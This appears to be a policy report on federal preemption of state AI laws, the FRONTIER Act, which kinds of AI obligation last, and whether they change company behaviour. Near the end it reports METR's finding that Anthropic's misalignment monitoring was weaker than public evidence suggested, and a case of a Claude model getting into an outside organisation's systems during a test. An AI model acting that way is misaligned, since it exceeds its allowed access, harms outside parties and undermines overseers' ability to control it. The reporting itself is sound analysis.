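In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework would preempt state laws on developer liability, shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Companies would have been freed from state duties without taking on comparable federal ones, much as under the moratorium.

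In the Senate, meanwhile, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, drafted a broad bill that would override only state laws that conflict with it. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation central to federal policy and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let the agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state law, even without a clause that expressly overrides it. This seems doubtful because the practices would be voluntary, and courts normally look for comprehensive binding rules before they conclude that Congress has left states no room to regulate.

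### The House drafts replace what they remove

The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, was one of the first bipartisan plans to pair an override with federal safety duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the draft. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states would have kept their general laws and their rules that apply after a model's release.

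The line between regulating how a model is developed and regulating how a product is offered is hard to draw. A rule that a chatbot must display a suicide hotline concerns how a company offers the product. A rule that the model must not encourage self-harm may require the developer to retrain it, which looks like development. Published accounts differed even on the most obvious targets, state laws like the one Illinois had just passed. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect them most. The Forum's reading fits the draft better, because the Illinois law singles out model developers and regulates how they manage risk before release.

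On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers fewer subjects but has no end date. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Trahan's office published it, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks
- incident reports to governments.

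The word "new" probably does not protect existing laws, because the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause is aimed at.

In exchange, the federal duties would grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to report safety incidents and publish a transparency report. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, a licensed outside body would have to assess whether its precautions are adequate. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic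 risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

Some of these duties are stronger than the state versions. The bill counts a developer's loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and it sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post on the forum LessWrong. The break-in at Hugging Face, which California decided was not reportable, would probably have qualified.

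On a plain reading, the three main texts would treat state duties as follows.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports for frontier developers | Overridden | Replaced for three years | Replaced with no end date |
| Colorado's notices and appeals for people affected by automated decisions | Overridden | Spared | Spared |
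| Colorado's duty on developers to document their tools | Overridden | Unclear | Spared |
| Chatbot rules that protect minors | Overridden | Spared unless they govern how the model is built | Spared |
| A bar on releasing dangerous models (no state has one in force) | Overridden | Unclear | Apparently spared |

The release bar in the last row falls outside the bill's three areas because it is not a duty to disclose, submit to an audit or report an incident. The clause is based on the duties that states passed and does not mention release bars, which they rejected. A court might still find that such a bar conflicts with the federal scheme.

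The main target has also changed. The moratorium, the December order and the FTC's theory all threatened rules like Colorado's on automated decisions. The House drafts leave most of those rules alone and focus on frontier models. By the time the drafts appeared, Colorado had removed the parts of its law that companies most disliked, and Washington had come to treat frontier safety as a national security issue.

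### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the federal replacement would take years to build. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its duty to publish safety plans that day, but the federal duty would not start until March 2028. Assessments by licensed bodies would start even later, because the Commerce Department must first write the rules and license at least one body. The sponsors could close this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties apply.

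The group, known as ARI, also warns that a clause meant for catastrophic risk could reach ordinary safety rules for patients and consumers. The wording supports this, because the parts on disclosure and most of the part on audits refer to catastrophic risk, but the part on reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. It also applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, however small. The bill might therefore override a state law that required developers of diagnostic software to report errors that had injured patients, without putting a federal duty in its place.

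Another weakness is that nothing in the bill ties the override to the federal duties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a statute. If they found that the federal disclosure duties violated the First Amendment, the ban on state disclosure duties could survive, and neither level of government would require disclosure. xAI's lawsuits make such a challenge plausible, although the California judge's refusal to block a disclosure law suggests that it may fail.

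Coverage could also shrink, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the duties to those models without a new statute, and states could not fill the gap in the three areas.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a national standard mainly object to the burden of complying with different rules in every state. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 regimes. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make a milder case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan argues that a single standard can protect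 the public without slowing innovation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, adds that the bill would spare smaller companies because it ties heavier duties to AI spending.

Frontier models are good candidates for a national rule. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for people who never elected its legislature. But the existing frontier laws are already similar, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's. State rules on hiring tools and chatbots differ far more, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those differences in place. Uniformity would therefore help mainly by preventing future divergence, such as more audit requirements like the one in Illinois.

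Alan Butler, who leads EPIC and defends state authority, argues that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Jung, who favours a federal rule, likewise thinks that only Congress can broadly preempt them.

The practical argument against a federal override is that states have already acted while Congress has not. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Anthropic did not go that far, but argued that any override should be read narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favour.

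Haworth's group also published surveys in the two lead sponsors' districts. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, 56% of respondents in Obernolte's district opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, and 63% in Trahan's district felt the same about local laws. These results are weak evidence of opposition to a national standard, because few people will endorse weakening a safety law, and respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned federal replacements.

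Narrowing the override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, opposed the June draft for barring states from enacting even light transparency rules. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited the override to risks that the federal bill itself addresses (Capitol Releases). Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, also praised the narrower override and the stronger audits (Capitol Releases). These groups cared more about the scope of the override and the strength of the federal rules replacing state law than about keeping every state law.

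### A federal floor and the new Congress

Senate negotiators were considering stronger federal duties than the House was. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September on talks among Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

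The draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody outside the talks can tell which ones because the text has not been published. For the same draft, senators from both parties were considering a federal duty of care and a federal power to block releases, even after states had backed away from similar rules.

On 19 November Trahan went further in the states' favour. Her new outline calls for a federal floor instead of a full override. Suppose a developer has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois will require it to hire an auditor from 2028. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would cancel that duty, and the developer's AI spending is too low to trigger the federal audit. Under a floor, Illinois could keep its audit requirement, but the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day one.

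Other comparisons would be harder. New York's law has no audit requirement, but it creates an office that can write new rules. Whether it is more protective than a federal law with audits depends on whether the laws are compared as a whole or one duty at a time. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide. If the courts do, companies could spend years not knowing which rule applies, which would undermine the main reason for a national standard.

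Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They expect the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. The change in control makes a federal floor more likely and a broad override less likely. It does not guarantee a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump, who can veto them, has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

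The FRONTIER Act will also have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January.

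## Why do some kinds of obligation last longer than others?

Five of the six types of AI duty have survived in one place and disappeared in another. The exception is staff training, which only the EU requires of companies in general, and the EU has weakened that requirement.

| Type | EU | US federal | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Kept, with a narrower register and a short delay to marking | Model cards for health software repealed | Added for chatbots and frontier models; narrowed in Utah and Colorado |
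| Staff literacy | Narrowed | No duty on companies | No general duty |
| Risk assessment | Delayed by 12 to 16 months; narrowed for some products | Kept in a narrower form for agencies' own AI | Repealed in Colorado, vetoed in Virginia, dropped in Texas; added by California's privacy regulator |
| Testing and audit | Kept for the most capable models | Reports on tests repealed; reviews now voluntary | Audits dropped in California and New York, added in Illinois |
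| Incident reporting | Kept, but without practical effect yet for high-risk systems | Crash reports narrowed | Added for frontier models in three states; repealed in Colorado |
| Prohibition | Kept and expanded | Added for publishing intimate images | Bans on deliberate misuse added in Texas; release bars vetoed or removed |

A duty's type is therefore a poor predictor of whether it survives. Chatbot notices and model cards are both disclosures, but no legislature has repealed a requirement for chatbot notices, while the US health department has abolished its requirement for model cards. Six other features might better explain which duties last.

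### Low cost to a few companies

If cost decides which obligations last, cheap duties on a few companies should outlast expensive duties on many. Most of the record fits this pattern. The road safety regulator estimates that crash reports cost about 110 companies some $22,000 a year each, and it still requires them. The state frontier laws apply most of their duties only to a few rich developers. Colorado's assessments, by contrast, would have applied to a wide range of employers, lenders and landlords. Europe's high-risk duties apply just as widely, and the European Union notes in the AI Omnibus that most European companies are small or medium-sized.

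The best-known theory of regulatory politics would predict something different. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their burdens and benefits fall on few parties or many, which gives four combinations (Stanford, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, 2001). When a policy burdens a few parties and benefits many, those it burdens have a strong reason to organise and the beneficiaries have a weak one. Wilson wrote of such cases that "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed" (quoted in Fung, Graham and Weil, *Full Disclosure*, 2007).

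Frontier laws have this structure, since a few rich developers pay and the people who might be saved from a catastrophe don't know who they are. Wilson's theory fits the release bars, which developers fought and defeated. It fits safety plans and incident reports less well, because those have lasted. Developers could have fought them harder but probably had little to gain, since publishing a plan costs a company of that size very little. Whether an obligation lasts probably depends on its cost to each company relative to the company's size. Covering only a few companies helps mainly because it leaves small businesses with no reason to object.

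However, an obligation that is cheap to meet does not always last. President Biden's order that developers report their test results was also cheap and covered very few companies, but it lasted less than 15 months.

### Victims people can picture

Obligations should also last longer if voters and politicians can picture the people protected by them. The bans on nudification tools fit this explanation. The European Union justifies its ban by the harm to "individuals, in particular women" and to children, whereas it justifies keeping the register of self-exempted systems by the need for market surveillance and accountability. In the United States, Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, and even plans to override state AI laws have repeatedly exempted rules that protect children.

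Most people who lose a job or a flat because of a biased score never find out why. Colorado's notices might change that, whereas the assessments the state repealed would have protected the same people without their knowing.

Visible victims don't always determine whether an obligation passes. California's governor vetoed a bill to keep dangerous companion chatbots away from children, who are highly sympathetic victims, and the frontier laws passed without any victims. A medical example fits the explanation even less well. In 1999 an expert panel found that medical mistakes killed at least 44,000 American patients a year and called for a new reporting system, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002). Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed naming the hospitals responsible for serious errors, and the proposal stalled. Visible victims seem to help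 most when the companies that would lose from a rule are few, disreputable or indifferent.

### Duties that already applied

A duty that companies already follow should be harder to remove, because they have paid to set it up and others have come to rely on it. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies why reforms unravel, argued in an interview with the Niskanen Center that laws last when they build coalitions with a stake in them, prompt investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) urge analysts to ask whether a policy will generate its own support or undermine itself, as well as whether it can pass.

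AI duties already in force do not seem to have been much safer from deregulation than those that were not. Companies were already subject to the model card and literacy duties when the health department abolished the model card duty and the EU weakened the literacy duty. The register of self-exempted systems survived an attack before anyone had to use it.

This is consistent with Patashnik's view that the protection takes about a decade to develop. He cites a study that found American federal programmes had a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of their first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of them would change or end within the decade. No AI duty in this record is a decade old. The crash-reporting duty had been in place for about four years when the regulator cut it back.

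His account also suggests why the model cards had so few defenders among the companies that wrote them. A developer can't recover the money it spent producing its cards, but it saves the cost of updating them if the duty ends, so its investment gives it no stake in the rule. An auditing firm, by contrast, loses customers if the law stops requiring audits. Illinois's audit duty could therefore gain a small industry of defenders once it begins in 2028, which a duty to publish documents would not.

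### Unfinished standards and authorities

Some duties depend on technical standards, guidance or regulators that do not exist yet. If this dependence makes them vulnerable to delay, duties that a company can follow from the law's text alone should start on time.

This explanation accounts very well for the timing of European duties. Chatbot notices began on schedule, but the high-risk duties, for which standards and authorities were late, did not. In Colorado, businesses also asked for more time because the detailed rules were unfinished.

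Dependence on further standards does less to explain which duties disappear. The health department repealed the model card requirement even though the rule listed all 31 items and needed no further standards. Lawmakers also have not always waited for standards or guidelines. The European ban on intimate images began before its guidelines were final, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement without national standards for audits.

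Companies that dislike a duty can also use missing standards as an argument for delay. How often they do this will be clearer in December 2027. If the European standards are ready by then and companies still win another postponement, the real obstacle was probably the cost of the duties.

### Support from leading companies

Duties may last because the leading companies already do what the law requires, or at least support it. The evidence is better for support than for existing practice.

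OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's audit requirement, which became law. California's proposed release bar failed, even though companies had voluntarily promised something similar in Seoul. A company gives up very little by making a promise it can later revise, and much more when a court can enforce that promise.

A duty's durability can also lead companies to support it. Fung and colleagues studied 15 American laws that require organisations to publish information and found that companies seldom had much reason to support such a law until it was in place or seemed inevitable. Some food manufacturers came to back federal nutrition labels because the alternative was a different label in every state, and because a uniform label helped them sell healthier products. OpenAI's move from opposing California's first frontier AI bill to supporting aligned state laws fits this pattern.

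Lawmakers also consider how companies will react when they choose which duties to impose. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure requirements spread because they suit every ideology and because corporations "would prefer to disclose than face other forms of regulation". Legislatures sometimes pass these requirements unanimously. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that disclosure does not work, so they see its popularity as a sign of weakness. A reviewer replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that the two professors overreach and that disclosure very often seems to work.

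Their political argument is better supported than that broad conclusion. California replaced audits and a release ban with a requirement to publish plans, and New York did much the same, as one would expect if companies see disclosure as the least bad option. But the argument does not explain why the health department abolished the model cards, or why the Commission tried to shrink the EU's register.

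### Scandals and incidents

A recent scandal can help create a duty quickly, as the one over Grok's pictures did with the European ban on nudification tools. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* argues that scandals turn vague public discontent into pressure that politicians cannot easily ignore, which creates an opportunity for reform.

An incident does not always lead to a new rule, and the break-in at Hugging Face has not yet changed any reporting rule. One difference from the Grok case is timing, since the EU already had a bill open to amend when the Grok pictures appeared, but California's legislative session was nearly over when the break-in happened. Another is that the Grok pictures humiliated recognisable people, while the main victim at Hugging Face was a company.

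Illinois is an intermediate case. Dougherty reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said at the signing that the harms were no longer theoretical, and mentioned a mass shooting he called AI-inspired and an attack on a municipal water utility. But the bill's text came largely from California and New York, so those events can have done little more than help it pass.

A scandal also tends to help create a duty more than it helps the duty last. Fung and colleagues observe that publicity fades, and political support with it, unless an organised group keeps up the pressure. They compare two disclosure laws that began in outrage. Washington State started to tell residents about released sex offenders in 1990, after a series of attacks, and its legislature strengthened the law in six different years between 1994 and 2005. Congress made labour unions publish their accounts in 1959, after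 hearings on corruption, but the system then stagnated for about forty years. Residents near a released offender had a strong reason to press for more. Union members had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies of forms that ran to over a hundred pages, and few organised to demand improvements.

Campaigners and politicians advocate for the victims of nudification tools, so the European ban on these tools has a fair chance of keeping its support. It is less clear who would defend the requirement for AI developers to file incident reports, which the public cannot read.

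### Two cases from outside AI

The EU simplification campaign that produced the AI Omnibus began with sustainability reporting. A 2022 directive would have required about 50,000 companies to publish detailed information on their environmental and social effects. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of them. The Council and Parliament went further, agreeing in December 2025 to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

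Lawmakers removed this disclosure duty for most of the companies it covered, even though it was in a statute, some of the companies had already published their first reports, and many institutional investors objected to the cuts. The reports were long and expensive, and the duty was about to reach thousands of smaller firms. The case supports the explanation based on cost and counts against the idea that a duty is safe just because it requires disclosure. It also closely fits the distinction between large and small companies, because the largest still have to report.

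The second case is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public American record of the chemicals that factories release. Fung and colleagues describe it as a compromise from the start that covered a limited list of chemicals and let companies estimate their own figures. In December 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let many more plants use a short form that names a chemical but gives no quantities. For most chemicals, a plant could now use the form for up to 5,000 pounds a year instead of 500, if it released no more than 2,000 pounds. Congress restored the old threshold in a spending law in March 2009.

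The inventory had been running for almost twenty years when the agency loosened its requirements. By then environmental groups, journalists and state governments relied on the figures, and several states sued to get them back. Some companies that had reduced their own pollution had pushed for the inventory to cover industries that were still exempt. This is the kind of coalition Patashnik describes, and it took far longer to form than any AI obligation has existed. Restoring the requirements took a friendlier Congress and president as well as the coalition.

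### What the public supports

Public support differs little between types of obligation, so it probably doesn't explain why some last longer than others. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults about AI regulation. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, found that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported review by independent evaluators before deployment, and 80% supported a federal power to block a risky system. Support for publishing test results was almost the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%).

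Three states require frontier developers to publish summaries of their tests, only one requires an outside audit, and none can bar a release. Public support for these three measures is far too similar to explain the difference.

The percentages also depend on the question. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the same month. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), puts support for oversight between 59% and 78%, depending on how the survey described the policy. The 59% was for national security testing of the most capable models. In a separate question, 86% agreed they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal in the survey.

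Poll questions that mention a drawback are more informative. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, though it did not ask about any particular rule. The University of Maryland asked whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions about people. Respondents heard arguments against the idea, and a majority found the one about government overreach convincing. Even so, 74% favoured the requirement, up slightly from 72% in 2024.

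Public support may not protect a law. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that polls taken when a law passes do not very reliably predict whether it will last, because most people know little about the law while interest groups follow every detail. He said opinion can still matter on a prominent subject. The American health reform of 2010 contained a popular rule that protected people with existing illnesses and an unpopular one that required everyone to buy insurance, and only the first survived. Model cards are less prominent, and few voters have yet had to form a view on them.

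### What the cases cannot separate

The next table shows how the six explanations apply to eight duties. The entries are judgments. "Rules complete" means that a company could comply without waiting for further standards or guidance.

| Duty | Fate | Cheap per company | Visible victims | Already applied | Rules complete | Leading companies in favour | Recent scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
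| EU high-risk duties | Delayed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado's assessments | Repealed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| State release bars | Vetoed or removed | No | No | No | No | Divided | No |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Added | Mostly | Yes | No | Mostly | Unclear | Yes |
| State frontier safety plans | Added and kept | Yes | No | In California | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Federal crash reports | Narrowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
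| Federal model cards | Repealed | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Federal reports on frontier tests | Repealed | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |

The high-risk duties, Colorado's assessments and the release bars lack almost every feature that might help an obligation last, so any of the explanations could account for what happened to them. High cost and unfinished standards always appear together. For example, proving that a hiring tool is fair is expensive partly because nobody has settled how to prove it. Cost is also hard to separate from company support, because companies are more likely to back a duty that costs them little. The Grok scandal had visible victims, so it is impossible to tell from the European ban whether the scandal or the visible victims mattered more.

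The most useful cases to compare are the crash reports and the reports on frontier tests. Both duties began under President Biden, both were cheap and already in force, and the Trump administration could end either without Congress. It kept crash reporting in a lighter form and ended the reporting of frontier tests. People get hurt in crashes, and the road safety regulator was using the crash reports to look for defects. The duty to report frontier tests had no visible victims behind it, and it was part of an order that Trump had promised to revoke. With only one case on each side, the comparison can only suggest that visible victims, or an agency that needs the information, can protect a duty that is legally easy to remove.

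Party politics may also matter. Patashnik cites research showing that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported. This pattern might help Illinois's law survive, since only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. But broad agreement can also remove a duty. Colorado's legislature was almost as united when it repealed its own assessment requirements.

### Different duties on the same companies

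It is easiest to judge whether an obligation's type itself affects its survival when cost and scope are roughly equal. The frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois come closest to this, because they put several types of duty on the same few developers. All three states required safety plans and incident reports, but only Illinois required audits, and no rule barring a model's release survived.

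The bars on release are weak evidence about whether an obligation's type affects how long it lasts, because no other duty in the bills carried a comparable cost. Audits are a better test, because a yearly audit is unlikely to strain a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Two of the three legislatures still dropped the audit requirement while keeping the requirement to publish a plan, so something other than cost or scope seems to have counted against audits.

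Audit requirements may be less likely to last because an audit lets an outsider contradict the company. Several smaller losses fit this explanation. For example, New York dropped its requirement for detailed test records, and the EU's register no longer includes providers' reasons. Companies must still describe themselves in both cases, but outsiders have less information to check those descriptions against.

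The pattern has clear exceptions. The EU gave its AI Office more power to inspect companies in the same regulation that trimmed the register, and Illinois's audit requirement passed with the support of two companies it will cover. If the type of obligation has its own effect, it is therefore smaller than that of cost, and laws in a few more states could reverse it.

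## Do the surviving obligations change what companies do?

If the obligations that cost companies least last longest, the surviving ones may not require companies to change anything important. So far, the evidence mostly supports this for published safety plans, chatbot notices and New York City's audits of hiring software. The clearest change in a developer's conduct in 2026 followed a public hack, which officials then investigated under laws that long predate AI statutes.

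Compliance alone is weak evidence that an obligation has an effect. A company that posts a required document might have written the same document anyway. An obligation has an effect only if the company does something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release until it has finished its tests.

### Safety plans in California

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The leading companies already had voluntary plans, so the requirement to publish changed little. But breaking a plan is now illegal, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

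Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but it said its plan required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it denied breaking the law. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that ability, since a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

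The group's last point is strong, because a developer that can settle every ambiguity in its own favour is safer with a vague plan than a clear one. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a breach would be more embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law, but it had apparently not announced a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the office can investigate without announcing it.

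Making promises legally enforceable may also have encouraged companies to promise less. Anthropic has long had a voluntary safety policy, and it added a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

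A company with two plans can try to limit the state to enforcing the less demanding one. But SB 53 is probably not the main reason for the wider retreat from safety promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition gives them enough reason to do so. The law did not stop them, since it lets a developer rewrite its plan if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

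### What outside readers found at Anthropic

California does not require anyone outside a company to check its safety documents, but Anthropic has volunteered for such checks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. These documents go well beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone (the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend).

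In METR's October review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

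An outside reader can therefore show that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence given, and that the public version makes the company look better than the private one. The reader cannot tell from reading alone whether that evidence is true or complete. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

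METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

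The two versions of the risk report show why access matters. Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it wrote privately that exceeding that factor seemed plausible. Without METR, the public would have had only the more confident statement.

These reviews have had some effect on Anthropic's conduct. In May, METR (2026) reported that an earlier risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. The reviewers expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

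A second, more important effect was that preparing transcripts for an outside reader uncovered an incident before that reader saw anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its own search had missed. The batch contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into an outside organisation's systems during a test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as severe.

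Developers can also publish unwelcome facts about themselves. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not covered 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic chose to write such a detailed report and to invite METR in, so its example shows what published documents and outside review can achieve but is weak evidence about developers that do only what SB 53 requires.

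### Labels and notices

Three studies suggest that telling people they are dealing with AI does little to change its influence on them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

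The second study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested labels on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers divided 2,610 people into four groups. One group saw no label, one saw a basic notice that the system was AI, one saw a warning about sycophancy, and one saw a warning that also described sycophancy's effects.

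The basic notice, which is the closest of the three to what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and most state chatbot laws require, made no detectable difference. The two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made them slightly less likely to say they would return. But they had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

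Deepfakes also still have some influence on viewers who have been warned about them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. The video still influenced participants who had read beforehand that it was a deepfake.

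A notice can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's opinion, because someone who confides in a chatbot may want to know that it is a machine. These experiments did not test the repeated reminders that New York and California require, or the machine-readable marks that help platforms detect artificial content. According to the literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), several studies find that labels inform users and can help against misinformation, but others find that labels make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

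The same review cites evidence that people engage less with labelled posts. If so, labels do affect businesses, but unhelpfully, because anyone who earns money from attention has a reason to leave them off.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires audits of hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must notify them, have the software tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, and post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races.

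Few employers appear to have posted audit reports or notices to candidates on their websites. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone, so an outsider can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. The EU's register of self-exempted systems is meant to prevent this confusion.

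Official checks added little at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part.

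Illinois will probably get a higher rate of compliance with its audit requirement for frontier developers than New York City has with its own. Illinois will have a handful of well-known companies to watch, and computing power and revenue determine whether the law covers them. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, compared with a few hundred dollars in New York City. But the audits can still be undemanding, and New York City's experience gives no reason to expect officials to notice a poor one unless someone is assigned to read it.

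### Investigations under older laws

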